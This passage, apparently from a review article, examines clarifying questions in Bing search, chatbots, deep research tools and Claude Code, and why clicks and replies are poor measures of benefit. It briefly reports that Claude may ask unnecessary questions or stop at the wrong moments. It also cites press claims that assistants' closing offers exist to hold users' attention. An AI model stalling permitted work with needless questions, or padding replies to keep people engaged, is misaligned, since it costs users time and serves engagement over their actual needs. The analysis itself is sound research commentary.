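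*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead used people's ratings of Bing's questions, from two datasets. Some of its results are the opposite of the click pattern. Raters called "What would you like to know about…?" good in 94% of cases in one dataset and 75% in the other, although it drew relatively few clicks. They never rated "What are you trying to do?" better than fair in the first dataset but always rated it good in the second, which suggests that there were very few examples of it.

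The two measures also differ on which searches need a question. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that short and ambiguous queries benefit most from one. But Bing's users clicked more often after long queries, and less than half as often when a query was ambiguous as when it had one meaning with several aspects to explore.

Both papers recommend specific questions, but they use "specific" differently. Zamani and colleagues call a question specific if it suits only some queries, so they count "What would you like to know about…?" as general. Rahmani and colleagues favour that question because it asks which aspect of the subject the user wants.

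Zamani and colleagues suggest that the click rate is low on ambiguous queries because one meaning often dominates and the top results already cover it, so most people can skip the question. Someone who meant the rarer thing may still need the question badly. Raters can allow for that person, while an average click rate mostly reflects the majority. A weakness of the ratings is that in one of the two collections, introduced by *MIMICS* (2020), they came from trained annotators judging other people's searches.

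Researchers have nevertheless used clicks as a sign of quality. *User Engagement Prediction for Clarification in Search* (2021) takes continued interaction with the questions to indicate "a well-designed system". In the counts that Zou and colleagues published, participants clicked an answer to about 26% of the poor questions, 66% of the middling ones and 63% of the good ones. A developer could therefore use clicks to remove poor questions, but not to separate middling questions from good ones. Even so, when Zou and colleagues trained a model to decide whether to show a question, they treated a click as proof that showing it had been right.

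### Wrong answers and the order of the options

People will answer many questions if doing so helps them find what they want. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested a system that searched for a product by asking the user questions about it. Participants were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, though some got tired or gave up because the questions were irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful. IntentRL's nine rounds look less excessive by comparison, although a question about a product is probably quicker to answer than one about the scope of a report.

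However, 12 to 17% of the participants' answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. If 15% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, only about one person in six will answer 11 questions without a mistake. A deep research system that treats every reply as a firm requirement would then often work from at least one false requirement. The simulated users in the deep research experiments were given their wishes in writing, so those experiments mostly leave out this kind of error.

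The position and size of the options can also influence the reply. Zamani and colleagues looked at cases where Bing had shown different users the same question and answers, but with two neighbouring answers swapped. With three answers, an answer did better on the left in 56 to 58% of cases, compared with about half if position made no difference. With four or five answers, the first position had no such advantage over the second, partly because the answers also differed in size and larger ones attracted more clicks.

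These effects are small, and a wrong click in web search wastes a few seconds. In deep research, an option that someone picks because it comes first could shape a half-hour run. The risk is probably greatest for users who have no clear preference before seeing the options.

### More questions in friendly conversation

People may also enjoy being asked questions, whether or not their answers improve the result. Zamani and colleagues cite a voice search study by Kiesel and colleagues, which concluded that users like being asked for clarification. If so, a satisfaction score can rise because the system seemed attentive.

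An experiment that predates the current assistants shows how ratings of a conversation change with the number of questions a chatbot asks. For *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook built a small chatbot whose rate of questions they could set in advance. Each paid crowdworker played an invented character, chatted with one version for six turns to get to know it, and then rated the conversation. More than 100 people rated each version.

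The most enjoyable version asked a question in 65.7% of its messages, compared with 50% for the version without this control and 28.8% for people in the original human conversations. Raters thought a version that asked in 48.9% of its messages was the best listener. Tuning the chatbot for enjoyment would therefore make it ask more questions than tuning it for listening.

Raters enjoyed the chatbot less when it asked questions in 99.5% of its messages, but only 11.9% of them said it asked too many. People can find a conversation worse without identifying the questions as the reason, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an assistant asks the right amount.

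The preferred rate is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT or Claude should ask questions. The participants were talking to get to know each other and had no task for a question to delay. See and colleagues doubt that people would tolerate constant questions in real social life. In a blog post about the experiment, See adds that paid crowdworkers may not be good judges of whether a conversation is engaging.

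### When Claude Code stops to ask

Clarifying questions delay the work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 500,000 interactive sessions and reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog post on the study by Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

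Anthropic also had Claude classify why it had stopped and why users had interrupted it. The most common reasons were these:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
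| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step on their own | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Vague requests account for only 13% of the stops. Asking the user to choose between approaches is also a clarifying question, since the answer changes what Claude builds, and together the two make up about half of the stops. Requests for credentials or approval serve other purposes. Some users among the 32% who supplied context or corrections may have been telling Claude something it should have asked about.

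Claude asks more often on harder tasks, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks contain more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of them, without judging which ones mattered, would also ask more often. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so at least part of this habit is deliberate.

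Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that a product feature called Plan Mode may affect the figures. Claude rated how complex the tasks were, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from reading the sessions to check those ratings. The figures also don't measure how often a user's reply changed the finished program.

Anthropic reports that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also released new models and changed the product during this period, so the figures don't isolate the effect of asking questions.

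### Asking first or assuming and answering

Bing shows its clarifying questions above the search results, so they don't delay searchers. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that searchers can skip the question and go straight to the results, which may affect findings about how people respond. An assistant that states an assumption, answers, and invites a correction works in a similar way. A clarification step in deep research, however, makes the user reply before any work begins. A poor question therefore probably does more harm there than it did in the experiment by Zou and colleagues. A good question may also help more in deep research than in search, where people can fix a misunderstood query in seconds.

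As people gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to shift towards letting it proceed and correcting it afterwards. By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off this requirement completely in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have found it easier to watch for mistakes than to approve every step.

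This is only indirect evidence about clarifying questions, because users who are asked to approve an action aren't being asked what they want. People who disliked the product may also have left before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Someone reading a long research report might never notice that the system had assumed the wrong country or period, so stating an assumption helps only if it is prominent enough to notice.

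To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would randomly assign people's own requests to an assistant that asks first, one that states its assumption and answers, or one that answers without comment. They would then measure how long each person took to get a usable result, including time spent waiting, replying and correcting. Neither Wu and colleagues' study with real writers nor IDRBench made this comparison.

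### Why clicks and replies do not measure benefit

Zamani and colleagues also tried to estimate whether Bing's clarifying questions helped. They counted users as dissatisfied if they left a result very quickly or soon typed a similar query. In sessions where users interacted with a clarifying question, dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower than on Bing as a whole. The researchers caution that the comparison is not fully representative, because Bing showed no question for many queries.

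The results are also harder to interpret because users chose whether to click. Suppose half of all searchers have an easy need and 20% of them end up dissatisfied, while the other half have a hard need and 40% of them do. The average is 30%. If three quarters of the people who click have an easy need, 25% of those who click will end up dissatisfied, about 17% below the 30% average, even if the question had no effect. If people with hard needs click more, the bias could run the other way and make a useful question look useless.

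A session log cannot show what the same person would have found without the follow-up question. A search engine could estimate this by showing the question to a random half of the people who type a query and comparing everyone in the two halves, including those who ignored it. Zamani and colleagues expected such a test to be difficult because clicking an answer starts a new search with a new page of results.

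Activity is a misleading measure of how useful clarifying questions are. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, participants who saw no questions made 1.8 searches per session, and those who saw one at every search made 4.4 to 4.8. Part of the increase was automatic, since every click on an answer submitted another search. In chat, a clarifying question likewise adds a message whenever the user replies, even if the reply is useless. If a deep research product won't start without a reply, the reply rate mainly measures how many people still want the report.

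Accepted closing offers are harder still to interpret. A user who types "yes" may get something valuable, or something that the first answer should have included. They may also spend half an hour on something they didn't need, as TechRadar's writer did. A developer who counts acceptances would record all three as successes. A high acceptance rate therefore couldn't show whether the offers exist to hold users' attention, as the press has charged. Nor would a low rate show how much time people spent reading offers they didn't want.

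A developer could test the offers by removing them for a random group of users, then asking both groups whether they got what they wanted and how long it took. The comparison would have to include everyone who saw an offer, because those who ignored it spent time reading it without benefit.
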